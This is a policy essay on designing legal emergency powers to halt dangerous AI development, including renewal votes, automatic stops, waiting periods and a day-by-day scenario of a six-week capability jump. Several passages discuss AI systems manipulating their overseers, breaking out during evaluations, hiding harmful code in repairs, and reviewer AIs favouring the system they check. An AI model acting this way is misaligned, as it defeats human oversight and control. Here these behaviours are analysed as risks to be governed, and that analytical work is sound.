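In that October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein described courts as deferring to presidents almost automatically in emergencies. The tariff ruling four months later is evidence against this. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) adds that a judge blocked the National Guard's deployment in Oregon after finding that the president's reasons had no basis in fact. But the Supreme Court issued the tariff ruling more than ten months after the president declared the trade emergency behind most of the tariffs. The government could refund the importers after that delay, but no court could undo what happened during ten months of a fast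 takeoff.

AI could also make government easier to supervise. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that AI systems automatically leave records of their reasoning and actions, which other AI systems could search for signs of abuse. An officer who quietly carries out an unlawful order leaves much less of a record. This helps only if someone outside the executive receives the AI records, so the article proposes automatic reports to a court or a congressional committee. It also supports training government AI to follow the law, not just instructions, though nobody has settled which laws the AI should follow or how it should judge unclear cases.

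### How self-declaration becomes permanent

An official who can declare an emergency first and justify it later might keep the power in several ways, one of which is to rely on a loose legal standard. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the country had too little energy, and he extended that emergency a year later without further explanation. Diamond observes that the administration was meanwhile trying to block wind farms, which would have supplied more energy. Such a contradiction does not end an emergency if the law never defines what an emergency is.

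The reviewer may also stop being independent. In El Salvador, the ruling party replaced the judges of the constitutional court in May 2021, ten months before the emergency began. In the United States, judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question they should not decide. Someone reviewing an AI emergency would face subtler pressure, because the official controls the AI system and most of the evidence about it, and a reviewer who wrongly ended the emergency would be blamed for whatever followed.

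Finally, the official can declare a new emergency when the old one runs out. In 2012 the president declared an emergency over uranium from Russian nuclear weapons, and the following year let a similar emergency from 2000 expire. That was harmless, because the new declaration protected the same property. But if the law requires stronger evidence or a larger majority for each renewal, a new declaration resets the requirement to its lowest level. A drafter can prevent this by counting the total time under all declarations based on related facts.

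Presidents' restraint used to make up for many of these weaknesses. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds that earlier presidents mostly held back, and that in 2019 President Trump became the first since the 1976 act to declare an emergency expressly to get around Congress. Rome's dictatorship depended on a similar norm of restraint.

### How automatic responses become permanent

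An automatic emergency response can become permanent without anyone abusing it, if the condition that triggers it never ends. A nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown lowers the high pressure that triggered it. But switching off an AI system that can break into defended networks does not erase the methods used to build it, and other laboratories will probably reach the same level. A rule that grants emergency powers "while any system has this capability" will therefore make them permanent in practice.

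The powers would also apply to more organizations over time. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the computing power needed for a given capability falls to about 1/216 after three years. A power that at first covered clusters of 100,000 chips would then have to cover clusters of about 460 chips to keep controlling the same capability. It would extend from a handful of companies to universities and ordinary businesses without a vote by legislators.

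The solution is to choose a reset condition that can be met. For a halt, the condition could be that evaluators have confirmed the system is contained. For a cyber emergency, the rule could test the system against current defences rather than a fixed set of practice networks. The emergency would then end once operators had repaired the flaws and the system failed to break in, even though it was as capable as before. Defenders may never catch up, so the emergency also needs an end date.

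Small changes to a threshold can also turn separate emergencies into a continuous one. The single alarm in the earlier example misfired in 1% of quiet weeks. If each alarm starts a 90-day grant, the chance of another alarm before the grant ends is about one in eight. If someone lowers the threshold until the alarm misfires in 10% of quiet weeks, that chance rises to about three in four. Most grants would then run into the next, even though each was lawful and limited to 90 days. A yearly cap on emergency days would stop this, with a new vote required to grant any beyond the cap.

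### The case for granting the powers anyway

Denying a government emergency powers can still leave dangerous power in private hands. A company whose system can break into defended networks has an ability that voters never gave it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name the leaders of AI companies, alongside heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. If the government could never intervene, a company's executives might gain the same unchecked control that a crisis clause is meant to prevent.

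The power to stop AI systems answers much of this objection, because a government can halt a company's system without taking it over. It helps less against a rival state. If a foreign government is weeks from a decisive lead, halting work at home makes matters worse, and leaders may want to direct computing power to defence. Forethought's policy article acknowledges this problem, noting that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition, and favours safeguards that do not slow adoption much. But leaders can almost always claim that a rival is weeks away, and outsiders have trouble checking, so the claim needs at least as much proof as the emergency itself.

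Short terms also have drawbacks. An adversary who knows that a power ends on 1 June may wait until 2 June. Operators may need a year to repair a power grid's software, and they will struggle to plan if the authority for the work could lapse every month. A legislature can reduce the planning problem by funding the repairs for a year under ordinary law and reserving the short term for powers such as surveillance.

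Posner and Vermeule, two American law professors, doubt that legal limits of this kind do much. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they argue that legislatures and courts are too slow and too poorly informed to control an executive in a crisis. They think politics restrains presidents instead, because presidents need public support, face elections and lose influence when people stop trusting them. Events in South Korea in 2024 partly support this view, since citizens and reluctant soldiers gave the legislature time to vote. El Salvador fits it less well, because most voters support the emergency, which falls heavily on people with little political influence. Political restraint also depends on the public being able to find out what the government is doing. If AI lets a president flood the news with tailored messages, as Rozenshtein fears, political restraint may weaken along with the law.

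### Making renewal harder

Ackerman proposes preventing endless renewal by requiring a larger majority each time. The table applies his proposal to a legislature of 100 members, all voting.

| Period after the first days | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

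Ackerman's rule reverses the American position since *Chadha*, under which a third of one house can keep an emergency in force. His rule would let about a fifth of the legislature eventually end one. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, requiring a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

The rule works only if the legislature has a sizeable opposition. El Salvador already requires three-quarters of the assembly to suspend some of these rights, and the 57 votes for renewal were 95% of the assembly. The opposite risk is that a small minority ends a necessary emergency, or demands favours for letting it continue. That risk is probably worth taking when the emergency gives the government more power, but less clearly so when it only halts one dangerous system, because a fifth of the legislature could release the system while evaluators still had evidence against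 it.

Ackerman designed his schedule of rising majorities for terrorism, and it is slow for AI. The 80% requirement would take effect after more than six months, when a fast takeoff could already be over. The same majorities could instead apply at two-week intervals, so that the 80% requirement would take effect after about six weeks.

Members of Congress have proposed simpler reforms. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, a 2019 bill under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), a draft from June, would also require Congress to approve each renewal. H.R. 3908, another bill in Congress, would instead give a new declaration 20 days on which the House or Senate is sitting, which can take two months. A crisis clause for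 AI should count calendar days and require the legislature to meet.

### Protecting the end date itself

A stricter vote doesn't stop an official who has made the vote meaningless. To do that, the law has to forbid certain actions for as long as the emergency lasts. Brazil's constitution, for example, bars amendments during a state of siege or when the federal government has taken over part of a state's functions. When the federal government took charge of security in Rio de Janeiro in 2018, the ban forced Congress to stop work on a constitutional amendment to cut pensions.

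El Salvador does not ban constitutional amendments during an emergency. In July 2025, with the emergency in its fourth year, the assembly abolished presidential term limits, lengthened the term from five years to six and brought the next election forward to 2027. The ruling party had enough seats to make these changes without an emergency, so a ban might only have forced it to end the emergency first, but that would have restored people's rights before the changes were made.

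A ban on postponing elections is harder to keep in wartime. Ukraine could not hold its 2024 presidential election under martial law and Russian bombardment. An AI emergency would rarely close polling stations, so a crisis clause could reasonably require elections to go ahead, with paper ballots if officials no longer trust the computers.

For AI, the list of forbidden actions has to include technical ones. During the emergency, nobody should be able to change whom the government's AI systems obey, train new systems to replace soldiers or police, or reserve the most capable model for a single office. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup, and that independent teams audit systems for hidden loyalties. These rules have to exist before the crisis, because an official who already controls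 the systems will have little reason to accept them.

Ending a grant of emergency power when a specified event occurs can shorten it further, as it did for Roman dictators. An AI grant could end when evaluators confirm that the developer has contained the system, when the developer completes a stronger one, or on a set date, whichever comes first. The second condition is useful because a stronger model changes the facts on which legislators voted. Someone other than the holder must decide whether the event has happened, or the holder will never announce it, just as El Salvador's assembly has never found that its emergency is over.

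The length of the term could depend on the pace of progress. If legislators think 90 days is acceptable at the recent pace, the term that allows the same gain in efficiency is 90 ÷ *m* days, where *m* is how many times faster progress has become. That gives 45 days at twice the pace and 9 days at ten times. But 9 days may be too short for evaluators already inside the company to finish their tests, and a holder of emergency powers who wanted more time would have an incentive to report a low *m*. Since *m* is hard to measure within weeks, a safer rule would start with the shortest term in which the legislature can meet and vote, perhaps a week, and lengthen it only after independent evaluators find that progress is slow.

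## Combining the designs, tested on a six-week jump

Giving an emergency power a short term limits what an official can do with it, but a halt also has to start early enough to prevent the harm. Applying each design to the same hypothetical emergency shows how early it would trigger a halt.

A sign of rapid self-improvement appears inside a laboratory on day 0. The report reaches the government on day 3, and independent evaluators need 18 days to check it. The jump is complete on day 42, after which a halt can't prevent the harm. All of these durations are assumptions. Three days is the ordinary reporting deadline in New York and Illinois. The June dispute over Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, which is slow for evaluators already inside a company but fast for anyone else. The jump runs at ten times the recent pace of progress, so algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 14 days and rises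 roughly eightfold in six weeks.

### Three designs, day by day

The self-declaration column uses the deadlines in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The automatic stop lasts 72 hours.

| Day | Verification first | Self-declaration | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The sign appears; work continues | The sign appears; work continues | An alarm suspends the system |
| 3 | The report arrives; testing starts | The official halts the work | The stop ends; work resumes |
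| 13 | Testing continues | Last day for the company to request a hearing | Work continues |
| 21 | Evaluators confirm the danger; the halt begins | Evaluators confirm the danger; the halt continues | Work continues |
| 42 | Halted, with half the jump done | Halted | The jump is three days from completion |
| 43 | Halted | Last day for the hearing decision | Work continues |
| 48 | Halted | The order lapses unless the official has made it final | The jump has been complete for three days |

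If verification has to come first, the order arrives on day 21, when efficiency has risen 2.8-fold. That is soon enough only because the harm doesn't come until day 42. If the loop sped up, with the three doublings taking 24, 12 and 6 days, efficiency would have risen only 1.8-fold by day 21, leaving more of the jump to prevent. But each further day of delay would then allow much more growth.

With self-declaration, the official halts the work on day 3, but the hearing decision may not come until day 43, a day after the jump would have been complete. In a real emergency the delay does little harm, because the work has been stopped for those 40 days. If the official was wrong, the developer loses 40 days of work before anyone rules on the order, and the official who issued it may also be the one who rules on it.

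The automatic stop is the fastest design but, on its own, the least useful. If nobody has issued an order by day 3, the stop ends and the jump finishes on day 45 instead of day 42. The stop could last until the evaluators finish, but then every false alarm would delay the developer by weeks without anyone having decided that the delay was justified.

### When there is no emergency

Suppose the test was faulty and the system is harmless. If verification comes first, the evaluators find the fault and there is no halt. Under self-declaration, the halt begins on day 3 and the evaluators find the fault on day 21. According to Representative Trahan's office, the July FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to rescind an order once the risk has passed. An honest official would therefore lift the halt after 18 days.

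An official who invents an emergency has no reason to lift the halt, so it can last 45 days, or 135 if the official makes the order final and no judge suspends it. The official can't misuse an automatic stop this way unless they can set the threshold or forge the reading.

| Case | Verification first | Self-declaration | Automatic stop | Which does best, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency: days of work before day 42 | 21 | 3 | 39 | Self-declaration, because it does not wait for proof or run out after 72 hours |
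| False alarm: days of needless halt | 0 | 18 | 3 | Verification first, because the proof never comes |
| Invented emergency: days of needless halt | 0 | 45 to 135 | 0 | Verification first or the automatic stop, because neither relies on the official's word |

Because the official can act without convincing anyone first, self-declaration does best in the real emergency but badly in the other two cases. Requiring verification first avoids every needless halt but uses up half the decision window.

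The ranking changes with the length of the window. With 90 days, verification first would leave 69 days to spare and probably be the best choice. With 14 days, its order would come a week too late. Evaluators who start from outside the company need at least 52 days from the first sign, so they would miss the six-week window too.

### A design in stages

Each design is strong at a different point in the emergency, so a drafter can use them in sequence. The automatic stop covers the first three days, a declaration covers the testing period, and a longer halt has to wait for the test results.

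| Stage | Days in the scenario | What it allows | Proof | Who agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 0 to 3 | Pausing research use of one system | One alarm | Legislators, in advance |
| Provisional declaration | 3 to 24 at most | Halting all work on that model and its successors | Written reasons, and an independent repeat of the result by day 10 | One named official |
| Independent confirmation | 45 days from the finding | A longer halt, or recall of a released model | A full finding | A court or panel outside the official's department |
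| Renewal | After that | Continuing the halt | A new finding | A majority of the legislature |

The alarm would also go straight to the evaluators on site, who could start on day 0 and finish on day 18. In the real emergency, the work would not resume before day 42. In a false alarm, the halt would last 3 days if the official saw no case for declaring an emergency, 10 if the result could not be reproduced, and 18 if only the full tests exposed the fault. An emergency that an official invented on day 3 would end after 7 days, because continuing it past day 10 would require an independent evaluator to have reproduced a nonexistent result.

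The combined design therefore still halts more harmless work than verification first would. With a single alarm as accurate as assumed earlier, a developer would face about five false alarms and one real one in a decade. If each false alarm took the full 18 days to clear, the needless halts would total 90 days, or about 2.5% of the decade. In return, the halt in the real emergency would begin 21 days sooner.

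An emergency power requires more proof and consent the longer it lasts, the more people it affects, and the harder it is to undo. A three-day pause of one research system barely affects anyone outside the laboratory, so one alarm is enough to trigger it. Recalling a released model affects every customer, so it should require a full finding.

The automatic stage should not grant added power, because a single alarm is wrong too often. The provisional declaration should not grant it either, because the person declaring the emergency would then gain from it. In the scenario, added power could begin on day 18 at the earliest, after a finding that a halt alone is not enough and a vote of the legislature. Each renewal would require a larger majority.

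Waiting until day 18 is a serious drawback if an official needs to find hidden chips in the first week, which is another reason to build chip monitoring beforehand. A judge on call could still approve a single urgent step, such as wiping infected machines.

### What existing proposals contain

Existing proposals contain most of the parts. ARI's blueprint comes closest, with its 72-hour order and court review. It would also have government examiners report any imminent severe risk that the rules don't cover, and always do a share of the examinations themselves so that the government could reproduce a private verifier's work. The FRONTIER Act adds the move from a provisional order to a final one, and the AI Kill Switch Act adds the switch. OpenAI plans autonomous shutdown, but only for its own systems.

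*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which considers how a government should run its own project to build AI that matches human intelligence, offers two useful additions. Technical staff, as well as leaders, should be able to trigger an emergency pause, which would help when no alarm fires. The capability level that staff must report should also be well below the level that stops work. Evaluators could then begin before day 0.

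Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a way to shorten the reporting delay. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, the time a message took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar channel from AI laboratories could save most of the three days in the scenario.

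The rest is inference from the six-week run. No current proposal combines all four stages, requires an independent repeat by day 10, or makes a long AI halt depend on a legislative vote. The time limits follow from the assumed durations, so a drafter with better figures should change them.

Better rules would not end all disputes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so young. The panel at the confirmation stage would face the same judgement calls, with more independence than the official but no better science.

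### Slowing AI so that verification fits

A government could slow AI development enough to leave ample time for 18 days of testing, instead of speeding up the emergency response. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation. The most relevant here is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new model with significantly greater capabilities could help improve future models. This is in effect an automatic stop that does not depend on an alarm working correctly, because it applies to every such model whether or not anyone has seen a sign of danger.

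In the six-week scenario, a 60-day wait would keep the new system out of research until day 60. The evaluators would finish on day 21, leaving 39 days to argue about the result. But Anthropic's recent internal models came one to two months apart, so the next model might be ready before the previous one's wait ended. The laboratory would then always be doing its research with a model at least one generation old.

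The wait would slow progress less than it seems to, mainly because of that older model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research would continue with a model that is only slightly worse. Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use a forecasting model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

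These figures will disappoint anyone hoping for the extra year or two that Amodei mentioned in September. They matter less for verification, which only requires enough time to test each model before it starts building the next, and 60 days is more than enough for that.

Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, four days less than the evaluators need in the scenario. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that Anthropic is slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when it should stop the car. Lifland is less critical, noting that even a short wait lets a company practise the technique.

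A waiting period also needs a rule for when a model counts as new, since companies save many versions during training and could release improvements in small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a solution. The developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a version's weights, and the waiting period runs from that date. A family of models must wait once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period, which stops a developer from avoiding the rule through small steps. Someone still has to measure whether a version is substantially more capable, and AI capability has no agreed unit.

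A waiting period does not make testing safe. OpenAI's models broke out during evaluations in July, and a waiting period would have allowed those evaluations. The automatic stop would therefore have to cover testing as well.

The draft SAFE AI Act would slow development more flexibly. It would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow and let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. But if these limits are among the measures delayed by 18 months, even a law passed in December 2026 would not impose them until June 2028. That may be too late if the companies' forecasts of full automation by 2028 are right.

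In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had made a more modest request in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not to start the slowdown itself. IFP found good evidence for the letter's claim that companies are rapidly automating their research, but only qualitative arguments that this is dangerous and that pacing is the right response.

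Under IFP's own version of pacing, officials would identify the riskiest kinds of automated research and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research or into making existing AI more widely useful. This partly answers the objection that a slowdown delays cures and economic growth, since people can benefit from today's models while the riskiest research is delayed. IFP also warns that if serious harm came first, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

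### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", accusing a leading company of shaping rules to suit itself and burden its competitors.

Anthropic has lobbied in its own interest. In October the press published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release even harder. But in that case the company stood to gain from weaker rules, whereas Sacks was objecting to stronger ones.

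The waiting period is an odd way to protect a leader, because it delays whoever has the best model and gives everyone else time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to be free to go further in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm. A company wanting protection from competitors and lawsuits would usually ask for the opposite.

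Sacks's objection is stronger against the rest of the plan. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income, and the agency that sets the waiting period will need technical advice from the companies it regulates. Exempting small developers would mostly solve the first problem. The government could reduce the second by employing its own evaluators, but not eliminate it.

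### A rival that does not stop

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The same concern applies to any emergency halt, since Chinese laboratories may take the lead if they continue while American ones stop.

The loss from a short halt is limited. If the United States were six months ahead, an 18-day halt at every American laboratory would use up a tenth of that lead, and a 63-day halt about a third. The combined design would normally halt one model at one company, so the country would lose less.

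Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal. This helps only to the extent that China's progress depends on copying. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

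Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, which would show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

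How much a rival's progress should count against a halt depends on the kind of emergency. If the developer is losing control of its system, lifting the halt because a rival is close means racing towards a system that nobody controls. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the same point about a government project, arguing that uncontrolled AI is dangerous wherever someone builds it. If the developer controls the system well and the danger is misuse, the rival's progress is a better reason to keep the halt narrow.

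A halt would also be easier to accept if each country could confirm that the other had stopped. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either country could use it to announce a halt within minutes, but not to prove that one had happened. IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor another country's computing power without its help, and wants government and industry to build a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify.

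Until such tools work, there is no adequate response to a rival that really is weeks from a decisive lead and will not stop. A crisis clause can at best require the reviewing body to examine the intelligence about the rival before anyone lifts a halt on those grounds. Officials who plan beforehand for a rival's breakthrough, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, would at least not have to invent a response in the week it happens.

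### Reviewers who need AI to check AI

By day 21 of the scenario, the system may have produced more code and experimental results than a team of people could read in a year, so the evaluators would need AI to search them. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that advanced models might manipulate their overseers or speed up research until people can no longer monitor it. The evaluators' AI could share the suspect system's flaws or even favour that system.

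Evaluators can reduce this risk by using older models, or models from another developer, and by comparing several. They can also rely where possible on things people can measure directly, such as electricity use and network traffic. ARI's plan to have the government repeat part of the private verifiers' work would expose some errors, as long as the two teams did not use the same AI.

The law also has to specify what happens when the evaluators cannot reach a conclusion. If a repeated test already supports a halt, an uncertain finding could justify one short extension while they try other methods. An uncertain finding should count as a refusal of any added power. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the riskier action, but it could keep a harmless system off for a long time if nobody could prove it safe.

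These measures stop working once only the suspect system, or others built like it, can understand the evidence. No review can solve that problem, because the reviewers would have to rely on the system they were reviewing or one like it. The only real protection is to keep research from advancing beyond what the people checking it can understand. This is the strongest argument for combining an emergency clause with a waiting period or the SAFE AI Act's oversight requirements.

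### Short stops that add up

A 72-hour stop every week would keep a system off for 156 days a year without any single stop lasting longer than the law allows. An official who could influence the alarm might use repeated stops to punish a company. They could also happen without any abuse, if the system had a real skill that set off the alarm at every restart.

Limiting the total time spent in automatic stops solves most of this. The law could allow each developer 12 days of automatic stops in any 90-day period and require independent confirmation for any more. If an alarm misfires in 1% of quiet weeks, the chance of five accidental stops in 13 weeks is about one in eight million. A developer that hit the limit would almost certainly have either a dangerous system or a faulty or rigged alarm, and both deserve an investigation.

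A similar limit should apply to provisional declarations, with related ones again counted together. The limits would rarely hinder the response to a real emergency, because the evaluators would already have had several stops in which to examine the system. This problem has the most satisfactory answer of the four.

### A stop that turns off the defenders

The system that sets off the alarm may also be protecting hospitals or banks. When the June order shut down Mythos 5, defenders of critical infrastructure lost access to it for two weeks.

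Pausing only the system's research work, and moving customers to an earlier version if theirs was dangerous, would avoid most of this harm. Laboratories should also run security monitors separately from research systems, so that a stop does not leave the laboratory unprotected at the worst time.

The new system may sometimes be the only one good enough to help, and annawang's waiting-period proposal has an exception for this. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it, an auditor could release only that version, and only for that incident. The body that sets the standards would later confirm or revoke the decision. The same exception would fit the combined design, although the developer shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss the auditor.

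The exception is hardest to use when the suspected system is the only one that can stop another system that has escaped. Engineers could run the suspected system on isolated machines and have people approve each repair before using it. This is slower than the attack, and a capable system might hide something harmful in a repair that looked sound. If the attack threatens lives, the official may have to accept that risk without knowing how large it is.
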